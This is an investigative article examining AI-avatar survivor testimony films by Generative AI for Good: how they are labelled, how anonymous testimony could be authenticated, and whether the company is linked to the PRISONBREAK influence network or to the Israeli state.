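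Students at the United Nations University built "Amina", an avatar that answers questions as a fictional Sudanese refugee in Chad, as a teaching tool. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* quotes it describing a terrifying escape in June 2023. On a phone screen, a short clip of Amina might look much like a clip of Maral. If the organisers are telling the truth, Maral's testimony differs because it comes from an interview with a real woman, but nobody outside the project is known to have heard that interview.

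### What the labels say, and what happens to them

In 2025 Mlamdovsky Somech told CTech that her audience should know exactly "what is fake, what is not", but her company has not consistently met that standard.

The fullest disclosure came in the testimony of a 14-year-old Druze girl from Suwayda, which the company showed in Geneva. According to The Jerusalem Post, the testimony included a spoken explanation that AI was hiding her identity to protect her life. Viewers are unlikely to miss a spoken explanation, and it stays in the film when someone reposts the whole video. Kayhan Life told its readers that Maral's face was artificial, but it doesn't indicate whether the video also discloses this, either in her words or in a caption.

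The YouTube video Johnstone embedded is titled "Iranian Testimony | Hearing Their Voice", which doesn't include the term "AI". The channel's name, Generative AI for Good, does include it, but a viewer could take it for the name of a charity that made an ordinary film. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic content and puts a label in the video's description, with a more prominent one on the player for subjects such as news. The critics don't say whether the Iranian video has a label, and the coverage doesn't describe how the project's website labels its films.

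Critics who reposted the material in April kept the information that it was AI-generated. The X post that IBTimes UK reproduces called the videos "AI-generated portrayals" of Iranian "victims". Quds News Network's caption said its screenshot came from an "AI-generated deepfake video" presented as testimony from an "alleged" victim. Both left out the makers' claim that a real woman had supplied the words. A sympathetic user could do the reverse and post 20 seconds of Maral's most painful lines without mentioning AI. Some viewers would mistake the avatar for the woman herself and feel cheated when they found out.

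Platform rules offer limited protection. In March X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that the videos were made with AI. Alimardani notes that X has published no data on how often it enforces the rule. A video of a woman talking to the camera may not count as one of armed conflict, and losing a share of advertising money would do little to deter someone posting for a cause.

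### Why an AI detector can't settle it

A detector checks pictures or sound for statistical traces that generation software leaves. If one flags the face in Maral's video as AI-generated, it confirms what the organisers announced on the day of release.

A detector of AI-generated faces would not help a reader decide whether Maral exists, because the face in her video is generated whether she is real or invented. If the detector flags 90 per cent of generated faces, the chance of a positive result is 90 per cent in both cases. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only when it is more likely under one of them, so a reader who thought it 60 per cent likely that Maral was real should still think so after seeing the result, even if the detector were perfect.

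Authentic footage can also mislead. Alimardani and Rigot describe a video from May 2025 of Palestinians cheering as they queued for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation backed by the United States and Israel. People on social media called the video AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no signs of that. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the footage was real but was deceptively presented as a sign that hungry people welcomed the foundation.

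Testing the soundtrack would be more useful, because the makers' claim that it is a "real voice" could be wrong. Strong signs of synthesis would show that the claim was false, or at least loosely worded. A clean result would suggest that a person spoke the lines, but that person could be an actress. The analyst would need a good copy of the file and a tool that works for the language spoken. WITNESS helped develop the TRIED benchmark because detection tools need testing under real-world conditions. General chatbots are a worse choice than detection tools. During the war of June 2025, according to anlen and Alimardani, X's chatbot Grok gave false verdicts on contested footage.

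### How investigators authenticate an anonymous witness

A witness who is anonymous to the public can still be known to the people who check the testimony. Criminal courts, for example, often hide a witness's name and face from the public gallery while the judges, and usually the defence, know who is speaking. The public then relies on the people who checked the testimony, so it needs to know who they are and roughly what they did.

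Under the Murad Code, published in 2022 and named after Nadia Murad, a Yazidi survivor who won the Nobel Peace Prize, interviewers should explain how they will use an account and what the risks are. They should obtain consent without pressure and leave the survivor in control, including when she changes her mind. The code doesn't provide a test of whether survivors are telling the truth, but an interviewer who follows it will have records of who explained what to the survivor and what she agreed to, which would help a reviewer.

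The company has published more about consent than about anything else a reviewer would look for. SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), the web entry for an award the project won, says the makers collected all the testimonies "ethically and with informed consent". This is a clear assurance, but not an audit. The same entry contains, presumably by mistake, the description of a film about a 12-year-old girl at a police boot camp. The Luma page for the project's March event in New York lists consent, control, anonymity and long-term safety as core principles of the session on survivors' testimony. Shirin anlen of WITNESS, who co-wrote its guidance on AI avatars, was due to speak on an earlier panel that day, so the organisers had access to an expert.

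They have not explained how they apply these principles, and two cases show why an explanation matters. The Druze girl was 14 when the company showed her testimony to diplomats. Neither newspaper explains who consented for her, or what will happen if she wants the film removed when she turns 18. Maral had attempted suicide twice in the weeks before her video came out. A survivor in that state can still make her own decisions, and telling her story may have helped her. But someone independent of the film should have confirmed that she understood she could withdraw, and that withdrawing would not erase copies strangers had already made. IICI points out that survivors may regret having shared their information.

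Checking a testimony also requires an unaltered original. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, sets standards for investigations that use public material from the internet. Investigators following it save a copy of a file, note where and when they found it, log everyone who handles it and calculate its hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one second of a recording changes it. For Maral's public video, these steps would establish who posted it and whether later copies differ, but they would not trace it back further than the company's channel.

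Applying the same routine to the raw interview would reveal more. The company could have published a hash of the recording on 9 March without disclosing its contents. An investigator who received the recording in May could then have computed the hash again and confirmed that it was the same file, and therefore older than the accusations. Publishing a hash now would prove only that the recording exists now. Neither hash would show that the speaker was a survivor, because a recording of an actress could be hashed in the same way. The company has not mentioned publishing a hash or lodging an original with anyone.

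An original image can settle a dispute over whether a picture is real. In April 2024, people circulated a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital that had been altered with AI to give him a third leg, and used it as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. Alimardani and Rigot report that the investigator Tal Hagin traced it to the unaltered picture. The altered version kept circulating, but anyone who looked into it could find out that it had been changed.

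Corroboration is harder, and the difficulty varies by survivor. In Geneva the project also presented testimony from Fauzia Amin Sido, a Yazidi woman whom the Islamic State abducted at 11 and who was later held captive in Gaza. Ynet names her and describes the international mission that rescued her, so a journalist could check much of her story. The Druze girl's account differs even between friendly outlets. Ynet reports that three men raped her, two of them in Syrian army uniforms, while The Jerusalem Post describes one masked member of the Islamic State. One of the papers may have shortened what she said, but a published transcript in the original language would clear this up.

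The company has released no evidence to corroborate Maral's testimony. Messages her family sent while she was missing might help, as might the recollections of a relative who saw her when she came home. A doctor trained to examine torture survivors could assess her injuries and psychological state. The findings might support her account but could not identify the men. Iran House may already have some of this material in its files. Publishing it would be reckless, so someone has to review it in private.

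The remaining way to check the testimony is review by a trusted outsider, but neither UNITAR's concept note nor the project's publicity names one. A reviewer could listen to the original, compare it with the film line by line, have a Persian speaker check the translation and question whoever conducted the interview. The reviewer would need to speak to Maral only after these steps, and only if she agreed, because making survivors repeat their stories can harm them. The reviewer could then publish a few sentences confirming that a woman gave this account and that the film represents it fairly, and stating which parts other evidence supports.

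Such a statement would answer the charge that the women are "entirely imagined", though some of Maral's details might remain unconfirmed. It would persuade critics only if it came from someone they couldn't dismiss as an ally of the company. Amnesty would be a good candidate because it has documented rape by Iranian security forces in detail and has also accused Israel of genocide in Gaza.

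## Whether the company is connected to PRISONBREAK or the Israeli state

Critics suspect that the Israeli state paid for the film. Confirming Maral's account would not show who funded it. No published evidence links Generative AI for Good to PRISONBREAK, although readers who skimmed the April coverage could have thought the company was part of that network. The company has documented ties to an Israeli ministry and to an association of intelligence veterans, but the best-documented ones concern a conference on antisemitism. No public record shows that a government body paid for the Iranian testimony or decided what went into it.

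### What Citizen Lab found

Darren Linvill, who helps run a media forensics centre at Clemson University in South Carolina, noticed the network first. His team found 37 X accounts that posted the same material at the same hours, and referred them to Citizen Lab. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), which Linvill co-authored, extended the list to 53.

The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians. According to the appendix, all but one were created in 2023. About 99.5 per cent of their posts came after they became active in January 2025, and the few earlier ones were reposts of other people's material. About half the accounts had registered with email addresses at the same obscure domain. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on their phones. Activity usually rose at 6 a.m. UTC and fell after 3 p.m. UTC, which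 are 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Israel in summer.

More than 50 accounts lay dormant together for over a year, then posted from desktops during working hours. This looks like a staffed operation, though an Iranian exile with an office job might also post from a desktop at those times. Fittarelli and colleagues had high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated.

The network used AI along with older tricks. During the war of June 2025 it posted AI-generated scenes of crowds at cash machines and a screenshot of a BBC Persian article that the BBC never published. It also reused other people's recordings and laid sound from one video over footage from another to make it seem that whole neighbourhoods were shouting "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies.

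In August 2025, PRISONBREAK shared a music video featuring three Iranian singers whom the government had imprisoned for supporting the 2022 protests. The video's makers used AI to generate the singers' likenesses and to change the words of a well-known protest song into a call for revolution. The video attributed invented words to real people, which is nearly the opposite of what Generative AI for Good says it does.

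### The Evin Prison video

On 23 June 2025, the day before a ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. Iranian authorities reported 80 deaths. Human Rights Watch placed the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. local time. The network's posts followed this order:

- 11:52 a.m.: The account @kavehhhame announced the strike, the network's first mention of it.
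- 12:05 p.m.: @KarNiloufar posted an AI-generated video that purported to show the prison entrance blowing up.
- 12:09 p.m.: Another account claimed to have heard the explosions.
- 12:36 p.m.: Accounts began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, with assurances that the area was safe.
- Within an hour of the last strike: @KarNiloufar posted a second, professionally edited video with the same appeal. It drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes.

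Several international news outlets republished the fake explosion as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted it about an hour after it appeared and had not withdrawn it when the study came out.

The fake went online 48 minutes after the first reported strike and a minute before the earliest genuine-looking footage of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X. They inferred that the operators had known about the attack in advance, but accepted that a professional team could conceivably have made the material quickly without warning. A short clip of one explosion doesn't take much more than 48 minutes to make. The second video, the coordinated appeals and the network's earlier posts on the first day of the war strengthen the case for advance knowledge.

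The second video is also the known PRISONBREAK material closest in subject to Maral's testimony. It combined AI imagery with apparently real footage of Iranian officials abusing detainees, a mixture similar to that in Hearing Their Voices. But it also contained an instruction for viewers to walk to a prison that Israel had just bombed, and Maral's film is not known to contain such an instruction.

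Nobody is known to have followed the advice. Apart from the second video, the appeals got very few views and almost no response from real users. In Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), an introduction to a podcast interview, Alberto Fittarelli says the campaign "never had any traction in real life". That seems true of the streets of Tehran, though professional news editors failed to notice that the explosion was fake.

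### Who ran the network

Fittarelli and colleagues compared three explanations of who was responsible against ten pieces of evidence. They asked whether each piece fitted each explanation, counted against it, or could go either way. Intelligence analysts use this method because evidence that fits every explanation, such as fluent Persian or skilful use of AI, does not help them choose between explanations.

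| Who ran PRISONBREAK | Likelihood | Evidence that fits | Could go either way | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Israeli government, directly or through a contractor | High | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The US government | Medium-high | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Another government | Low | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These ratings are rough judgements, so "high" and "medium-high" ratings for two rival explanations don't mean that each is more likely than not. Posts timed to Israeli air strikes are much stronger evidence than Sa'ar's repost, because most governments would find that timing hard to arrange, while Sa'ar could have been fooled by the same video as the journalists. In their text, the researchers treat his repost and the posting hours as inconsistent with an American operation, but in their table they treat both as ambiguous.

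Fittarelli and colleagues favour the Israeli explanation but state that they "cannot conclusively attribute PRISONBREAK". X no longer gives outside researchers the account data that might identify the operators. Fittarelli and colleagues sent X their list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when they published.

More recent reporting makes it somewhat more plausible that an Israeli agency was behind PRISONBREAK. News Times' *Israeli outlet owned by top Trump donor reveals Mossad influence operations* (2026) relays a claim that a branch of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, built what one source called a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts before Israeli operations against Iran. The report is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. The description fits PRISONBREAK, but it would also fit any other network of fake accounts aimed at Iran.

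Suspicion can fall on a company like Generative AI for Good because a contractor may have been involved in PRISONBREAK. The study names no contractor and does not mention Generative AI for Good. A PDF from August 2026 is still the original version 1.0, dated 2 October 2025.

Citizen Lab names companies when it has the evidence. Its report *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) used digital infrastructure to identify a campaign by BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations. The PRISONBREAK study doesn't mention Generative AI for Good, so it isn't evidence against the company. But the omission doesn't clear the company either, because the researchers were following X accounts and had no reason to examine a maker of testimony films.

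### How a headline joined the two

IBTimes UK follows its headline about an "Israeli-linked project" directly with a discussion of PRISONBREAK, without saying that the subject has changed. Abier Khatib's post about Generative AI for Good appears further down, between two sentences about the fake explosion at Evin Prison. A reader would naturally assume that the project in the post and the network in the text are the same. The article never claims this, so the company has no statement to refute.

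The IBTimes UK passage around the post also gets the Evin story wrong. It reports that one account posted the fake video at 11:52 and a second shared it at 12:05, but the 11:52 post only announced the strike. The mistake cuts the time available for making the video from 48 minutes to 35, which makes advance knowledge look more certain. The article also attributes the later video's views and likes to the fake explosion video, and it ends by presenting PRISONBREAK as a "confirmed" example of a state operation, a claim Citizen Lab was careful not to make.

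The rest of the article describes the investigation by Haaretz and TheMarker. Five people with direct knowledge told the papers about a project that recruited native Persian speakers to run fake X and Instagram accounts promoting Reza Pahlavi and the return of the monarchy. One source said the Israeli government had "indirectly funded" the project through a private contractor. The project used AI to help write the posts and make a video, "Next Year in a Free Tehran", which shows Pahlavi walking through the city with Israeli officials and reportedly had millions of views.

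It is unclear how closely this campaign was related to PRISONBREAK. IBTimes UK calls the campaign "separate but linked". Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* describes parallel investigations by the newspapers and Citizen Lab, while L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* says that Citizen Lab's research supported the newspapers' findings. The two campaigns were active in the same months and both aimed to remove the Iranian government, but that could be true without them sharing staff. No critic has quoted a passage in which Haaretz or TheMarker names Generative AI for Good.

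The fake woman who invited Iranian women to share their stories on Telegram is the detail closest to Maral's case. @KarNiloufar, the account behind the false Evin video, also linked to a Telegram channel, called Womens1404 after the Iranian year that began in March 2025. Nobody has shown that the two were the same, or that a story from either reached a film-maker. But if real women wrote to a fake persona, whoever ran it may still have their stories, so a reporter trying to find out how Maral came to the project would have good reason to ask about it.

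The known facts about the company's project and the two covert campaigns compare as follows.

| | Hearing Their Voices | PRISONBREAK | The pro-Pahlavi campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Generative AI for Good, under its own name | Hidden behind more than 50 fake X accounts | Hidden behind fake accounts on X and Instagram |
| Main audience | Diplomats, campaigners and the public outside Iran | Iranians | Persian speakers |
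| Message | Listen to survivors of wartime sexual violence | Rise up against the government | Restore the monarchy under Reza Pahlavi |
| Use of AI | Faces, and some voices, for testimony said to be real | Invented events and false performances by real people | Posts and promotional videos |
| Disclosure | The face is artificial; accounts of the voice conflict | None by the network | None reported |
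| Evidence of state direction | None published | Considerable, all of it circumstantial | One source's account of indirect state funding |

These differences make it unlikely that the same team produced all three. They are weaker evidence against a common sponsor, since one government could pay for both open and covert persuasion. Anyone alleging a common sponsor would still need evidence connecting the company to the money or to the people running the accounts.

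### What evidence of a link looks like

Citizen Lab did find such connections for another X account, @TelAviv_Tehran. The account opened in May 2025, promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians, and calls on Iranians to overthrow their rulers. Its presenter, "Sarina", is supposedly a reporter from Iran, but AI generates her appearance and everything she says. The account has acknowledged that she is artificial. Nobody has publicly identified its operator. Its videos of a synthetic Iranian woman talking to the camera about the regime resemble Maral's video far more than PRISONBREAK's depictions of bombs and bank queues do.

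Fittarelli and colleagues examined one @TelAviv_Tehran post that had 163 reposts, but restrictions on X meant they could see only 83 of the accounts that had reposted it. They judged 70 of those to be purchased engagement, meaning accounts that a vendor uses to make a customer's posts look popular. All 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

This overlap may have an innocent, or at least less damaging, explanation, because a vendor of fake reposts can have many unconnected customers. The researchers saw only about half of the resharing accounts, and they chose only one post to examine. If they had found nothing else, the fair conclusion would have been that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK probably bought reposts from the same vendor.

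The timing on the day of the Evin strikes is harder to explain that way. @TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-generated video of the prison in flames about four minutes after @KarNiloufar's fake explosion, while Israel was reportedly still bombing. @TelAviv_Tehran and the network also posted at least five of the same videos, and neither was always first. According to the post ID numbers in the study's appendix, which encode the time of posting on X, a PRISONBREAK account posted a parody with Iran's supreme leader in the role of Hitler about 13 minutes before @TelAviv_Tehran did. @TelAviv_Tehran posted a compilation about protests and executions about six minutes before a PRISONBREAK account did. If one side had simply been copying the other, the same side would probably have posted first each time, though both could also have been taking videos from a third source.

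@TelAviv_Tehran seems to have registered with a Gmail address and behaved differently from the network in several respects, which is some evidence against coordination. Fittarelli and colleagues still concluded with medium confidence that the account and the network were at least partly coordinating.

Nobody has reported that the same purchased accounts promoted Generative AI for Good's films, that a PRISONBREAK account had one of them before its release, or that the company shares registration details with the network. It isn't clear that anyone has looked. The study predates Hearing Their Voices, so it couldn't have covered the project. A researcher with access to X's data could check who spread Maral's video in March 2026.

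Finding the video on a PRISONBREAK account would not be enough to show that the company was connected to the network. The network cropped a protest recording from VOA Farsi, an American-funded broadcaster, and passed it off as footage from an account holder's own neighbourhood, but this is not evidence that VOA Farsi was part of the operation. A covert network calling for revolt would have reason to share a rape survivor's testimony whether or not the people who made the video approved.

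Disclosing that a face is synthetic does not prove independence. The operator of @TelAviv_Tehran admits that its presenter is artificial, yet researchers still suspect the account of working with a covert network. A better argument for Generative AI for Good is that its founder works under her own name, so reporters know whom to ask about the company's funding, although none seems to have published an answer.

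### The company's ties to Israeli institutions

Quds News Network names three of the company's collaborators: Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, networks tied to Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation. The outlet offers no documents, but the company confirms the collaboration with the ministry and the connection to Unit 8200 in its own publicity.

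Evidence of a partnership does not establish that a government controlled the work. "Collaboration" can mean anything from a shared logo to years of joint work. Funding means that one side paid the other, or paid for something on its behalf. Direction means that a government chose the subject, influenced the script or set the release date. A ministry can sponsor a conference without influencing what its organisers film next, and an intelligence service can direct a project while hiding its involvement and funding.

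*Hack the Hate*, a registration page for a conference on online antisemitism at Microsoft's premises in Tel Aviv, confirms the partnership by naming the 8200 Alumni Association and Generative AI for Good as organisers. It openly describes the event as "in partnership with" Microsoft, the ministry, the World Zionist Organization, a New York Jewish federation and an Israeli bank. The event took place on 10 September, apparently in 2024. The Jerusalem Post's article, written in cooperation with both organisers, reports that Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech met the association's head, Chen Shmilo, on a trip to New York arranged by the ministry and the Gesher Leadership Institute.

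The article describes sessions on deepfake detection, hate speech and Holocaust education, and doesn't mention Iran. The conference took place more than a year before the January 2026 crackdown, so it can't have been about the events in Maral's testimony.

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, and its veterans have founded many of the country's technology companies. The 8200 Alumni Association is a veterans' organisation separate from the unit. It planned the conference together with Generative AI for Good, and CTech's *8200 Alumni Association* still described Shmilo as a co-founder of Hack the Hate in October 2025. His remark that technology against disinformation can be "dual-use", sold to defence customers as well as civilian ones, described a market that Israeli start-ups might enter, and isn't evidence that the unit commissioned films from Mlamdovsky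 Somech.

The most direct statement about funding comes from the company's founder, Mlamdovsky Somech, who told The Jerusalem Post that the public sector "helped sponsor" a campaign with 28 partners. The article gives the same number of partners for "Listen to My Voice", the 2021 films about murdered Israeli women, so she almost certainly meant that project. She gave no amount, and "public sector" could mean a ministry or local councils. Public support for an Israeli campaign against domestic violence is unremarkable, but it shows that she has worked with government backing before and was happy to say so.

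The clearest disclosed support for Hearing Their Voices is free voice technology from ElevenLabs. Generative AI for Good has not published a full list of funders, and in its publicity it uses "partner" for organisations that may have given money, provided a speaker or only allowed their name to be printed. The project may have received an undisclosed government grant, or it may run on private donations and free software.

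The record of Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs is a better reason for suspicion than anything Quds found. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that the ministry had commissioned a covert campaign of fake accounts and websites aimed at members of the US Congress, and had allocated about $2 million to it. Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv, ran the campaign. The ministry denied involvement. If the report is right, the ministry has already hired a private Israeli company for the kind of work that critics accuse Generative AI for Good of doing, and reporters have good reason to ask whether it did so again. But Stoic worked behind invented news sites, and the Times tied it to the ministry through officials and documents about the operation, while the public evidence about Generative AI for Good consists of a trip, a conference and a logo.

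The evidence of a NATO connection is even weaker. CTech also reports that the campaign on domestic violence reached NATO, but neither CTech nor Quds News Network names a meeting or document, and no known NATO publication confirms the claim. Israel is not a NATO member, so even a confirmed presentation there would be little evidence of Israeli government control.

The events that promoted Hearing Their Voices abroad had many official participants, but their programmes list no Israeli ministry. UNITAR and its co-organisers named no Israeli ministry among the sponsors in Geneva. Luma lists the Supreme Druze Religious Council, a religious authority that represents the Druze community in Israel, as a partner for the company's day-long meeting in New York. The council was probably involved because the project includes Druze testimony.

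On 13 March 2026, four days after Maral's video came out, Mlamdovsky Somech was due to present the project at the Czech Republic's mission to the UN. The concept note, *Roadmap to Accountability* (2026), is by The Dinah Project, an Israeli group that seeks prosecutions for the sexual violence of 7 October. Most of the other opening speakers represented Israeli or Jewish organisations, and the panel was to include a Ukrainian lawyer and an official from the British Foreign Office. The organisers wanted governments to impose sanctions on groups that use sexual violence in war and to press for them to be added to the UN's blacklist. The AI testimonies were part of this political lobbying, which the participants did under their own names, with a Czech ambassador as host. The note doesn't specify which survivors' films the audience would see.

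The organisers timed the release of Maral's video for the session "Voice of Iranian Women". The overlap between two accounts of that week suggests that Israel's UN mission may have hosted the session. If it did, an Israeli government body helped to present her testimony to an audience during a war with Iran. That would be the closest known state involvement with the Iranian film, and the company should have told viewers about it. Hosting the session would still only have promoted a finished video, which a government might do for any film that suited it. It would not show who commissioned the work.
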